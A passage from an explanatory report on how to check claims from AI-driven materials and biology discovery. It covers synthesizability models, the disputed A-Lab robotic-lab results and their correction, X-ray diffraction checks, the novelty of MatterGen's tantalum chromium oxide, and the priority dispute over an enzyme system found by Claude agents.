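ΔG is the energy change when the target forms, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁ measures how strongly the ingredients favour a rival product, and C₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover ingredients. Of 2,495 published recipes for oxides of two metals, 92% score below 100 meV per atom. LaGaO₃ scores 40. LaNb₃O₉ scores 102, but chemists have made it, so 100 is only a rough guide.

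### Models that predict what chemists can make

Some machine-learning models skip these calculations and predict directly whether a material can be made. They learn from published successes, but chemists rarely report failures, so the models have few reliable examples of what doesn't work. They have to treat unreported materials as unlabelled, because some may be easy to make.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested four such models on 2,673 hypothetical oxides from a generative AI model. Only 16% of the oxides were less than 100 meV per atom above the hull and also had a recipe scoring below 100, but three of the models approved 50%, 72% and 77%. The fourth, SynthNN, approved 14%, which is close to the 16%, but it approved only a quarter of the 136 oxides on the hull. All four models gave the same result for just 14% of the oxides.

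Nobody tried to make these oxides, and their energies came from CHGNet, which was wrong about nearly half of the crystals it predicted to be stable in Matbench Discovery, so the results are uncertain for oxides near the 100 meV limits. They are more convincing for the 679 oxides over 200 meV per atom above the hull, because CHGNet's typical error is much smaller than that. Making any of these 679 would be exceptional, but the three more lenient models accepted between 39% and 66% of them.

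Attempts to shorten GNoME's list call for similar caution. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) finds that 92,310 of the 554,054 structures in an expanded version of the list pass on two scores for whether a laboratory could make them. The paper also reports that its model cannot handle disordered compounds, so the 92,310 may include many crystals whose metals would mix.

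### What happened in the furnace

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted compounds that databases placed on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. Only eight compounds formed, in the predicted structure or in another ordered structure with the same composition. Chemists had already reported three of the eight. Ten targets gave a disordered version of the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into other phases. One formed an unrelated solid solution, and the team could not identify the products of the other four.

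Success in making a predicted compound depends heavily on its chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Its targets belonged to a single well-understood family, and the six that formed pure samples were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. Another project attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. The hull is also a fairly good guide to which phosphosulfides, compounds of a metal with phosphorus and sulfur, can be made. *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides* (2026) reports that chemists have made 60% of the phosphosulfides it screened that lie on the hull.

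The Florida team then looked for features that could have predicted its results. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a disorder probability below 0.2 on Jakob and colleagues' model, lay below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database and had no unstable vibrations. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. This is encouraging, but the team identified the criteria using the same 34 results, and some of the successes were already known compounds that the disorder model may have seen in training. The success rate on new compounds could therefore well be lower.

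### Checks before synthesis

Reading the formula takes seconds, so it makes sense to do that first. Calculating stability and comparing recipes take minutes with a machine-learning model or hours with DFT, and experiments typically take days per material.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Read the formula and structure | The charges in a salt or oxide cannot balance, the crystal contains loose gas molecules, or an element is unobtainable |
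| Treat very similar metals as one element | The result matches a known compound |
| Estimate the probability of disorder | It is above about 0.2 |
| Look up the compound in several databases | It is stable in one and unstable in another, or only a few meV below the hull |
| Count the computed rivals | Researchers have calculated few other compounds of the same elements |
| Recalculate with a better functional | The compound moves above the hull |
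| Calculate the vibrations | Some frequencies are imaginary |
| Compare possible recipes | Every available set of ingredients favours another product |
| Simulate the X-ray pattern | The ordered and disordered versions look the same |

Disagreement between databases about a material's stability is a reason to recalculate before giving up on it. ScCrC₂ formed in the Florida experiments although two of the three databases put it about 26 meV per atom above the hull. A high probability of disorder is a stronger warning than such disagreement. Fourteen of the Florida targets had a probability above 0.5, and the team could not show that any of them had formed the predicted crystal.

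The X-ray measurement could not have settled the question for some of those targets. In the predicted crystal Al₈FeCo₇, iron and cobalt occupy separate sites, but the two elements differ by only one electron, so the peaks that would reveal their ordering have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak. The team made the sample but could not tell whether the iron and cobalt were ordered. Simulating the pattern beforehand would have shown that the experiment needed a different measurement.

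## Checking what a robot laboratory made

The Florida chemists judged for themselves what their furnace had produced. At A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, software had to judge the products of 355 recipes in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. A correction in 2026 changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and the count to 36 compounds from 57 targets. Most of the dispute that led to the correction was about how to read X-ray patterns.

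### How the loop works

The A-Lab team searched the Materials Project for compounds that had no entry in the ICSD and lay on or within 10 meV per atom of the convex hull. It excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in data extracted from 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 would survive in air, and the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

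For each target material, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures finds similar known materials and proposes up to five sets of ingredients based on those used to make them. Another model suggests a heating temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and record its X-ray pattern for eight minutes.

A neural network then identifies the phases in the pattern. It has learned to recognise simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that contain the same elements. The software runs the network 100 times, randomly switching off some of its connections each time, and accepts the phase that comes up most often. A separate program estimates how much of each phase the powder contains.

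If the target makes up more than 50% of the product by weight, A-Lab stops working on it. Otherwise an algorithm chooses another recipe, meant to avoid intermediate compounds that leave too little energy to drive the final step. This worked for CaFe₂P₂O₉. At 800 °C the first recipes produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which would release only 8 meV per atom by combining into the target. The algorithm then chose a different pairing of iron oxide and phosphate, which formed CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ as an intermediate. This left 77 meV per atom for the final step, and at 1,000 °C the target made up 75% of the product.

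Every decision in the loop relies on the software having read the previous pattern correctly. A-Lab stored 88 reactions it had inferred from its products so that it could skip recipes leading to intermediates it had already tested. This can cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies an intermediate, it may skip a recipe that would have worked.

### What a diffraction pattern can show

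A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at angles where the waves from successive layers of atoms are in step. This happens when

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments plot the intensity against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. The height of each peak depends on which atoms are in which layers.

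The pattern doesn't directly record which elements are present, so two compounds with the same arrangement of atoms and nearly the same spacings look alike. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Dara*, a paper about software for identifying phases. They heated chromium oxide with manganese oxide and found that two known compounds, MnCr₂O₄ and CrMn₁.₅O₄, fitted the result about equally well. Their repeating blocks have edges of 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms. The sample's edge was 8.454, so its composition was probably in between. Mixtures are even harder to identify, because one phase's large peaks can hide another's small ones.

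Chemists usually interpret powder patterns by Rietveld refinement. The analyst lists the phases that might be present and assumes a crystal structure for each. The software computes the pattern that this mixture would give and compares it with the measurement at every angle. It then adjusts the amounts of the phases, the sizes of their repeating blocks and the widths of the peaks until the two curves agree as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

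R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, cᵢ is the computed intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more certain readings. A lower R_wp means a closer fit.

A close fit doesn't prove that the assumed structures are correct. The software cannot select a phase that is missing from the list, and different structures sometimes give identical patterns. A less symmetrical structure also has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit better even if the extra detail isn't real.

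R_wp is also a poor guide to ordering because it adds up the mismatch over the whole pattern. A missing peak may barely change the total even if it is the only sign of an ordered structure. Leeman and colleagues note that slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the mismatch as much as a peak the model leaves out. An expert looking at the two curves would worry much more about the missing peak.

Szymanski and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement that they trained A-Lab's refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They rewarded it for lowering R_wp in as few steps as possible. It then estimated the amounts fairly accurately in three test mixtures of two known compounds. That is useful evidence that it could measure proportions once it had the right list of phases, but its training did not reward it for finding other explanations of a pattern.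 The program could also stretch or shrink a crystal's repeating block by up to 10%, although the blocks of many related compounds differ in size by closer to 1%.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave raised problems with A-Lab's results on social media soon after the paper came out. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a full analysis, which they published in March 2024. They counted 36 compounds as claimed successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

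| Problem | Number of the 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | KBaPrWO₆, whose pattern has clear peaks that the model leaves out |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, for which the team fitted a disordered crystal |
| There is no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
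| The compound is correct but already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because many compounds had several problems. Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, had the first three. The published fit missed several peaks, and the critics could account for all the obvious ones with four known substances. Two were leftover ingredients, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. The other two were BaSnO₃, which made up 44% of the powder, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, in which tin and zirconium share sites at random, which made up 21%.

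The most common problem was missing evidence of ordering. Five of the compounds contain lead, antimony and a third metal. The Materials Project lists them as ordered, with the third metal on its own sites, but chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. The critics add that the compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment with variants dating back to ancient Egypt. The ordered and disordered crystals of the tin compound have almost identical patterns, so A-Lab's measurement could not have shown that it had made the ordered one.

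MgTi₂NiO₆ is a similar case. The critics fitted its pattern adequately with a known disordered crystal and 2% nickel oxide. They did not prove that the ordered crystal was absent, and they say a very careful measurement of the peak heights might still find evidence of it. They think it is up to the A-Lab team to provide that evidence.

Another group's work suggests that a structure could be wrong for reasons other than disorder. Leeman and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, one of A-Lab's reported successes, and solved its structure. Its atomic layers stack in a sequence that repeats every six layers, not every twelve as predicted. The researchers used their own sample, so A-Lab's could in principle have been different, but A-Lab's poor fit gives no reason to think so.

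The critics concluded that A-Lab had correctly made at most three of the predicted compounds, or 5% of its targets, and that other researchers had already reported all three. The closest to a discovery was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound for which the algorithm had found a better route, because mineralogists described a natural form of it in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

The critique used X-ray data read off the published graphs, which made the data less precise, and it describes its fits as open to improvement. For some compounds, it only matched the peaks to known phases, without a full refinement. These limits matter less for its main conclusion than they would for a claim of new materials, because showing that A-Lab's evidence was inadequate only required finding known substances that explained it about as well.

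### Magnesium nickel oxide

The case of Mg₃NiO₄ is simple enough to check by hand. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same arrangement of atoms as table salt, and they form solid solutions in any proportion. The repeating block of magnesium oxide has an edge of 4.214 ångströms, and that of nickel oxide has an edge of 4.1718. A-Lab's product had an edge of 4.20311. Vegard's law, which assumes that the edge changes in proportion to composition, gives the share of metal sites occupied by nickel:

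x = (4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

That is very close to the one-quarter nickel in Mg₃NiO₄, so the powder probably had the intended composition. But an ordered crystal with the same composition could have almost the same edge, so the edge cannot show whether the metals have separate sites.

The peaks can. In the predicted crystal, nickel occupies the corners of the cubic repeating block and magnesium the centres of its faces. Layers of atoms half an edge apart then alternate between an even mix of the two metals and pure magnesium. The full sequence repeats only after a whole edge, or about 4.203 ångströms. With the usual copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is about 1.541 ångströms, this produces a peak where

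sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) ≈ 0.183

which puts the peak at a 2θ of about 21.1°. In a disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition. Waves from the layers halfway between then cancel the reflection, and there is no peak at that angle.

A-Lab's pattern has no peak where ordering of the nickel and magnesium ions would produce one. Nickel ions have 26 electrons and magnesium ions have 10, so ordering should have been easy to see. The product was therefore an ordinary solid solution, which chemists had studied for decades. The corrected paper's supplement cites a 1992 report of a series of these solid solutions as the closest match in the literature.

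A-Lab's own attempts to make Mg₃NiO₄ failed, and the researchers obtained it only after they reground the product and heated it again. Szymanski and colleagues treated this as a way to speed up a slow reaction. But regrinding and reheating would also even out a solid solution whose nickel was unevenly spread, so the improvement is not evidence that an ordered compound had formed.

### The response and the correction

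Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 and provided further data that he said confirmed the syntheses, according to Chemistry World (2024). He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new evidence as supporting A-Lab's success in making compounds from the right ingredients.

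This is a fair defence of the robotics, which the critics also praised, but it doesn't answer the objection to the claimed discoveries. A rough reading of a pattern may be good enough for choosing the next recipe, but the paper had also used those readings as evidence that new materials existed. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who did not co-write the critique, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting, but that someone with the right knowledge still had to work out what A-Lab had made.

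*Nature* published the correction more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) say that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty. They had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Removing it reduced the number of targets to 57 and the number of reported successes to 40.

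The researchers also refined all the patterns again by hand, and reviewers assessed this work after publication. They confirmed 36 of the 40 compounds and judged the other four inconclusive because the targets' patterns were too similar to those of known phases. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

The new definition of "novel" is hard to reconcile with the original text, which said that 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports, to the best of the authors' knowledge. For 44 of its 57 targets, the corrected supplement cites an earlier report of the same compound or a closely related one.

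In that table, 38 of the 42 targets that A-Lab or its staff made, or may have made, have a match in the literature, compared with 6 of the other 15. The loop may therefore have succeeded most often where chemists had already made something similar. The researchers may also have searched the literature more thoroughly for compounds they believed they had made, which would exaggerate the difference.

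### Two different groups of 36

Both the critique and the correction refer to 36 successful compounds, but these are not the same 36. The critics started from 43 compounds, including two, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, that people had obtained by reheating samples. They set aside seven as partial successes because the target made up less than half of the product, which left 36.

The correction's 36 leaves out both reheated compounds, as well as Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the four inconclusive ones, but it doesn't leave out the partial successes. At most 33 compounds can therefore be in both groups, and at least three of the correction's 36 must be compounds the critics counted as partial successes. It would be wrong to say that the correction confirmed the same 36 compounds that the critics had rejected.

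A-Lab used the 50% rule to decide when to stop looking for a better recipe, not to decide which targets counted as successes. The original total of 41 included partial successes, in which the target had formed in amounts below that threshold.

### Does a disordered product count?

The correction did not settle the main disagreement. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered target or a partly disordered version with the same composition and basic structure. It argues that databases have to list compounds as ordered because standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom on a site. On this view, an ordered entry in the Materials Project stands for whichever version forms in the furnace.

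Leeman and colleagues reject this. Disorder can change how a crystal conducts electricity, responds to magnetic fields or speeds up reactions, so they regard the two versions as different materials. They also object that a disordered product is usually already known, even if nobody has made the ordered version.

The two sides therefore disagree less about some of the powders than their conclusions suggest. According to the corrected paper, each of its 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues say that known materials can explain nearly all the patterns. Both statements can be true of a disordered crystal, since one side counts it as a version of the target and the other as a known material. But where the critics found a mixture of other compounds, the two sides disagree about what is in the powder.

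The A-Lab team's definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can produce a substance with a chosen composition. It is a weak test of the prediction itself, because the computed energy belongs to the ordered crystal. For Mg₃NiO₄ at 1,000 °C, with a quarter of the metal sites occupied by nickel, random mixing lowers the free energy by about

½ × kT × [−¼ ln ¼ − ¾ ln ¾] ≈ 31 meV per atom

where the factor of ½ is there because only half the atoms are metals. The A-Lab team calculated that forming the ordered compound would release just 11 meV per atom. Disorder alone could therefore explain why the metals mixed into a single phase, and the synthesis says little about whether the ordered crystal is stable.

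The Florida team counted ordered and disordered products separately. If the A-Lab paper had done the same, readers could have applied either definition of success. The reanalysis was only a reproduction using the original X-ray data, so it leaves some doubt about the compositions.

### How to identify the product

Someone checking a robot laboratory's product should first try to explain the pattern with known phases, including leftover ingredients and material from the equipment, such as alumina from the crucible. The search should extend beyond the ICSD, which lacks many disordered compounds. For example, it had no entry for the disordered version of MgCuP₂O₇, although chemists had reported that version in 1990.

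If known phases leave some peaks unexplained, the checker should compare how well an ordered version of the new phase, a disordered version and a mixture of simpler compounds fit the data. If two models fit equally well, the checker should prefer the more symmetrical one. Simulating the patterns beforehand would have shown that A-Lab's scans, which started at 10°, could not record the peak at 9.3° that would reveal ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄.

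Software can make this comparison less laborious. Dara, which Ceder's group developed after the A-Lab dispute, searches through combinations of phases, refines the promising ones and reports all those that fit well. Fei and colleagues tested it on two sets of 20 samples:

| Test | Dara | Jade, a commercial program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of known powders, eight-minute scans: all phases correct | 20 | 18 | – |
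| Products of real reactions: all peaks explained | 15 | 7 | 16 |

The first row is better evidence of accuracy because the researchers knew what they had put into each mixture. For the reaction products, nobody knew the right answer for certain. The expert also used suggestions from Dara, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a wrong set of phases can still explain every peak. Dara is a clear improvement on a program that returns one answer, but it isn't designed to determine which elements share a site. It can show that ordered and disordered versions both fit, but it can't determine which one is present.

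The checker then needs to measure the composition, since the recipe shows only what went into the furnace. For one of its failures, CaCr₂P₂O₉, the A-Lab team used an electron microscope equipped to identify elements and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, when the ingredients should have given 0.66. Much of the phosphate had evaporated. The same measurement would also have been useful for CaNi(PO₃)₄, which A-Lab reported making. Its predicted X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so X-rays alone could not show that any calcium had entered the crystal.

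Because these measurements usually average over much of the sample, the powder should be as pure as possible. Heating the powder for longer and regrinding it between rounds often makes it purer, but A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours. A product that is just over 50% pure may be a good starting point for a better recipe, but solid-state chemists normally expect a much purer sample before they accept a new compound.

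Some questions need another technique. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so they can distinguish some elements that are nearly indistinguishable with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues describe earlier neutron experiments on phosphates related to CaNi(PO₃)₄, in which nickel shared the crystal with zinc or cobalt. The nickel ions were slightly more likely to occupy the smaller of the two kinds of site, so the crystals were partly ordered. If the laboratory can grow even a small single crystal, X-ray diffraction from it is usually much better than a powder pattern for solving an unknown structure.

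Finally, a specialist should refine the pattern by hand, compare the measured and computed curves by eye, and check that the structure makes chemical sense. This takes time, and Leeman and colleagues warn that an automated laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

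## Checking whether a finding is new

Once a specialist has identified what a powder contains, the checker can ask whether anyone has found it before. "New" has at least four meanings, and a team often has evidence for one while its readers assume another.

### Four meanings of "new"

A finding can be new in the sense that it was absent from the system's training data. The system then did more than repeat an example, but the finding may already be known, because the training data may not cover everything people know. The A-Lab team later explained that "novel" meant new to its prediction platform, which is close to this sense.

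It is easy to check whether a database already contains a finding, but every database has gaps. The A-Lab dispute showed that the ICSD had no entry for a disordered copper phosphate that chemists had reported in 1990.

A careful team can say at most that it found no earlier report of a finding, not that none exists. The literature includes old journals, theses, patents and papers in other languages, some of which use different names for the same thing, and nobody can search all of it.

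Finally, a finding may be unknown to specialists in the subject. This is different from being absent from the literature, because specialists often know things they haven't published, and they also forget or never see old papers.

A problem listed as open in a database may already be solved in the literature. In a well-known mistake in October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed the problems as open, but Bloom meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. Weil deleted the post after Bloom objected that it misrepresented what GPT-5 had done.

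GPT-5's search was still useful, because it found papers that the list's maintainer had missed. The episode is also weak evidence about whether AI can solve open problems. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest known crystal

Searching for a crystal by its coordinates is unreliable because the same crystal can have many sets of coordinates. A chemist can choose a different repeating block, double it or rotate it, and all the numbers change. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate the materials space* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) proposes a search that avoids this problem.

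Their method relies on the distances between atoms. For each atom in the repeating block, a program lists the distances to its nearest neighbours, from shortest to longest. These lists stay the same however someone draws the block. The program then pairs up the lists of two crystals as closely as possible and measures how much they differ. A crystal's novelty is its distance from the most similar known crystal:

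novelty(S) = the smallest d(S, Q) for any known crystal Q

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are simple examples because, within each crystal, every atom has the same list. Each atom has six neighbours at half the edge of the repeating block and twelve at the edge divided by √2. The table uses these 18 neighbours and takes the largest difference between two crystals' lists as the distance between the crystals. A real search would use more neighbours.

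| Crystal | Edge (Å) | Six nearest (Å) | Next twelve (Å) | Distance from magnesium oxide (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium oxide | 4.214 | 2.107 | 2.980 | 0 |
| A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide | 4.203 | 2.102 | 2.972 | 0.008 |
| Nickel oxide | 4.172 | 2.086 | 2.950 | 0.030 |

A-Lab's product is extremely close to magnesium oxide. The ordered crystal the team had hoped to make would be about as close, because its atoms would be in nearly the same places and the lists ignore which element each atom is. A search by formula for Mg₃NiO₄ could easily miss the resemblance to magnesium oxide.

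Widdowson and Kurlin report that their method can find a crystal's nearest neighbours within seconds on an ordinary computer, even if someone has changed the repeating block, shifted the atoms slightly or replaced the elements. They tested it on the 43 materials attributed to A-Lab and found near-duplicates in the ICSD and the Materials Project.

The matches in the Materials Project are unsurprising, since the A-Lab team took its targets from there. Those in the ICSD are more informative, because the team had selected compounds without an entry there. But a match that ignores which elements are present shows only that the arrangement of atoms was known, so the compound itself could still be new.

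The same comparison could also find repeats within a single list. If two of GNoME's predictions have almost the same geometry and differ only in which of two similar metals occupies each site, a chemist might reasonably count them as one material.

### Choosing a threshold

A checker who wants to label crystals automatically has to choose a distance below which two crystals count as duplicates. This is difficult because databases contain many legitimate near-duplicates. Chemists measure the same crystal at different temperatures and pressures, or repeat an old measurement with a better instrument. Different compounds can also share an arrangement of atoms. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are only 0.03 Å apart in the table, but only nickel oxide is magnetically ordered at room temperature, so deleting either one as a duplicate would remove a real material from the database.

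Heating a crystal can change its geometry more than replacing one of its elements does. Magnesium oxide expands by about 1.3% between room temperature and 1,000 °C, which lengthens the distance from each atom to its twelve second-nearest neighbours by about 0.04 Å. By geometry alone, magnesium oxide at room temperature is more similar to nickel oxide than to magnesium oxide at 1,000 °C.

No single distance threshold can separate new materials from known ones. A loose threshold rejects compounds that are new, while a strict one misses duplicates that were measured under different conditions. It works better to rank the nearest matches by distance and then compare their elements, compositions and measurement conditions. With thousands of predictions, a threshold can still help decide which ones a chemist should look at first.

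### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a model that generates crystals by refining a random arrangement of atoms step by step. Users can ask it for crystals with a chosen property. The team trained it on structures from the Materials Project and Alexandria, another large database of computed crystals. To test whether its predictions were new, the team compared them with both databases and the ICSD.

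As a proof of concept, the researchers made one predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆, by heating chromium metal with tantalum oxide. MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but the researchers reported that tantalum and chromium shared sites at random in the powder. They still presented the compound as new.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the powder was a known material. It has the same structure as rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide. Chemists had reported TaCrO₄, a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with this structure, in 1971, and others published its atomic positions a year later. Tantalum occupies half of the metal sites in TaCrO₄ and would occupy a third of them in TaCr₂O₆.

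The two structures are described differently, partly because one is turned by 90° relative to the other. Even after Juelsholt turned the older crystal to match, its oxygen atom was listed at (0.295, 0.705, 0), in fractions of the repeating block, while the MatterGen team's was at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5). But the older crystal's symmetry puts another oxygen at (0.205, 0.205, 0.5), and Juelsholt found that the remaining difference was smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement.

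This case also shows why a fixed threshold is risky. The published coordinates give a length of about 1.99 Å for one type of metal–oxygen bond in the newer structure and 1.93 Å in the older one. This difference is larger than any in the table above, so a threshold strict enough to separate magnesium oxide from nickel oxide would also classify these two reported structures as different crystals.

Juelsholt repeated the Rietveld refinement of the powder with Microsoft's published X-ray data. In the original refinement, the values that describe how far atoms vibrate were zero, which is physically impossible. Vibration and the share of tantalum both affect the heights of the peaks, so a mistake in one can distort the estimate of the other.

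| | MatterGen team | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of metal sites occupied by tantalum | 33% | 43% |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Mismatch between model and data (χ²) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

In Juelsholt's interpretation, the powder is slightly closer to TaCrO₄, whose metal atoms are 50% tantalum, than to the compound that MatterGen predicted. Measuring the composition of the whole powder might not show which interpretation is right, because the first column implies about 2.1 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and the second about 1.8. The ratios are this close because the extra impurity contains much of the missing chromium. Measuring the composition of individual grains would be more useful.

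Juelsholt's figure is also uncertain. The details of Microsoft's instrument were not available, so Juelsholt had to assume a correction for it in the new refinement, and recommends measuring the sample again. But the result does not depend much on the exact size of the vibrations. With a value ten times smaller, the share of tantalum was still 41%.

Nobody seems to have reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before. But tantalum chromium oxides were already known to keep the rutile structure at any tantalum share up to about 65%, so the predicted compound belongs to a known series. Anyone could claim an almost unlimited number of "new" compounds by choosing slightly different ratios.

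Juelsholt accepts that a new ratio can matter if it opens up an unexplored region or improves a property. TaCr₂O₆ does not appear to do either. Microsoft's team measured its bulk modulus (resistance to compression) at 169 gigapascals, while another group had reported 181 for TaCrO₄. The measurements came from different laboratories, so the gap may not be exact, but there is no sign that the new ratio is better.

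The disordered form of TaCrO₄ was in the reference set that the MatterGen team used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions were in the training data. The paper's subtitle, which says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", is a little too strong because TaCr₂O₆ has a different ratio of metals from those entries. Such a difference could also let a known material get past an automated check, because a program that only compares crystals with the same formula would never have compared TaCr₂O₆ with TaCrO₄.

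A database match can also be wrong. The Materials Project listed Ta₂CrO₆ as an experimentally verified rutile crystal, although its tantalum share of 67% is just above the point at which the structure becomes distorted. The ICSD did not have this error. A checker who finds a match should read the original paper before rejecting a claim.

The case against this one compound is much stronger than the case against MatterGen as a whole. Juelsholt looked through the model's other public predictions and found no other matches with reported compounds except some iron oxides. The MatterGen team had already acknowledged that those were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing, so the paper does not include the team's explanation of the zero vibrations or the missed match.

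### The enzyme that Claude's agents picked out

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme is about a claim that may be new to the literature but already known to specialists. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. It comes from a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Claude appeared to be the first to notice a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the known enzyme. Each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic calls the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

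*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes agents that collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent spotted repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing the system to human reviewers as new. A literature search cannot find results that another team has not published.

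Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who disputes the discovery, first came across these enzymes in 2022, and his team studied them for four years without publishing. He told the New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families.

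Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. His comment supports Mestre's general point but doesn't show that they all knew about the repeats.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". This doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. If his account is right, Anthropic may have been the first to report the pattern but not the first to notice it. Dated drafts from his team could settle who noticed it first. According to Recul, outsiders could not yet compare the two groups' evidence as of 16 October.

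Mestre had used Claude heavily for analyses and to discuss unpublished work. It could also read parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, Sabah reports. He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. If it did, the pattern would have been in the training data and so would not be new even in the narrowest sense.

Anthropic denies this. In a statement reported by Bot Mutiny, the company said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he can't tell whether his work played a part and does not accuse the company of taking it deliberately. He has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*.

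In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that Claude found the pattern independently, since long repeats are easy to see once someone looks at the right stretch of DNA.

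It doesn't rule out that training made the model more likely to look there or to find the system interesting, though there is no public evidence that training did so. An outside search of the training data for Mestre's terms and sequences would test this much better than either side's account.

Mestre also objects to the word "autonomous", though this objection concerns credit rather than whether the pattern was new. He argues that experts had set a narrow problem and prepared the data, so he would call the work AI-assisted even if Claude had reached the result independently.

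Anthropic's human scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This is good evidence that the repeats are active, but it doesn't show what they do. According to Bot Mutiny, the team acknowledges in its technical report that it has not shown that the enzyme works. Recul reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the work for Anthropic's announcement, called it "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study.

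Biologists do not yet know what ART does, which limits both the importance of the finding and the claim that it is new. They cannot say whether ART is a new kind of molecular machine or a variant of a known one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar system. Anthropic's team posted its paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, but as of 16 October it had not been peer reviewed.

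### How to search for earlier reports

It makes sense to begin with the quick searches and involve specialists once those have come up empty.

| Step | Sign that the finding may not be new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write down exactly which part is supposed to be new | Earlier work already describes that part | The enzyme in ART, as opposed to its repeats |
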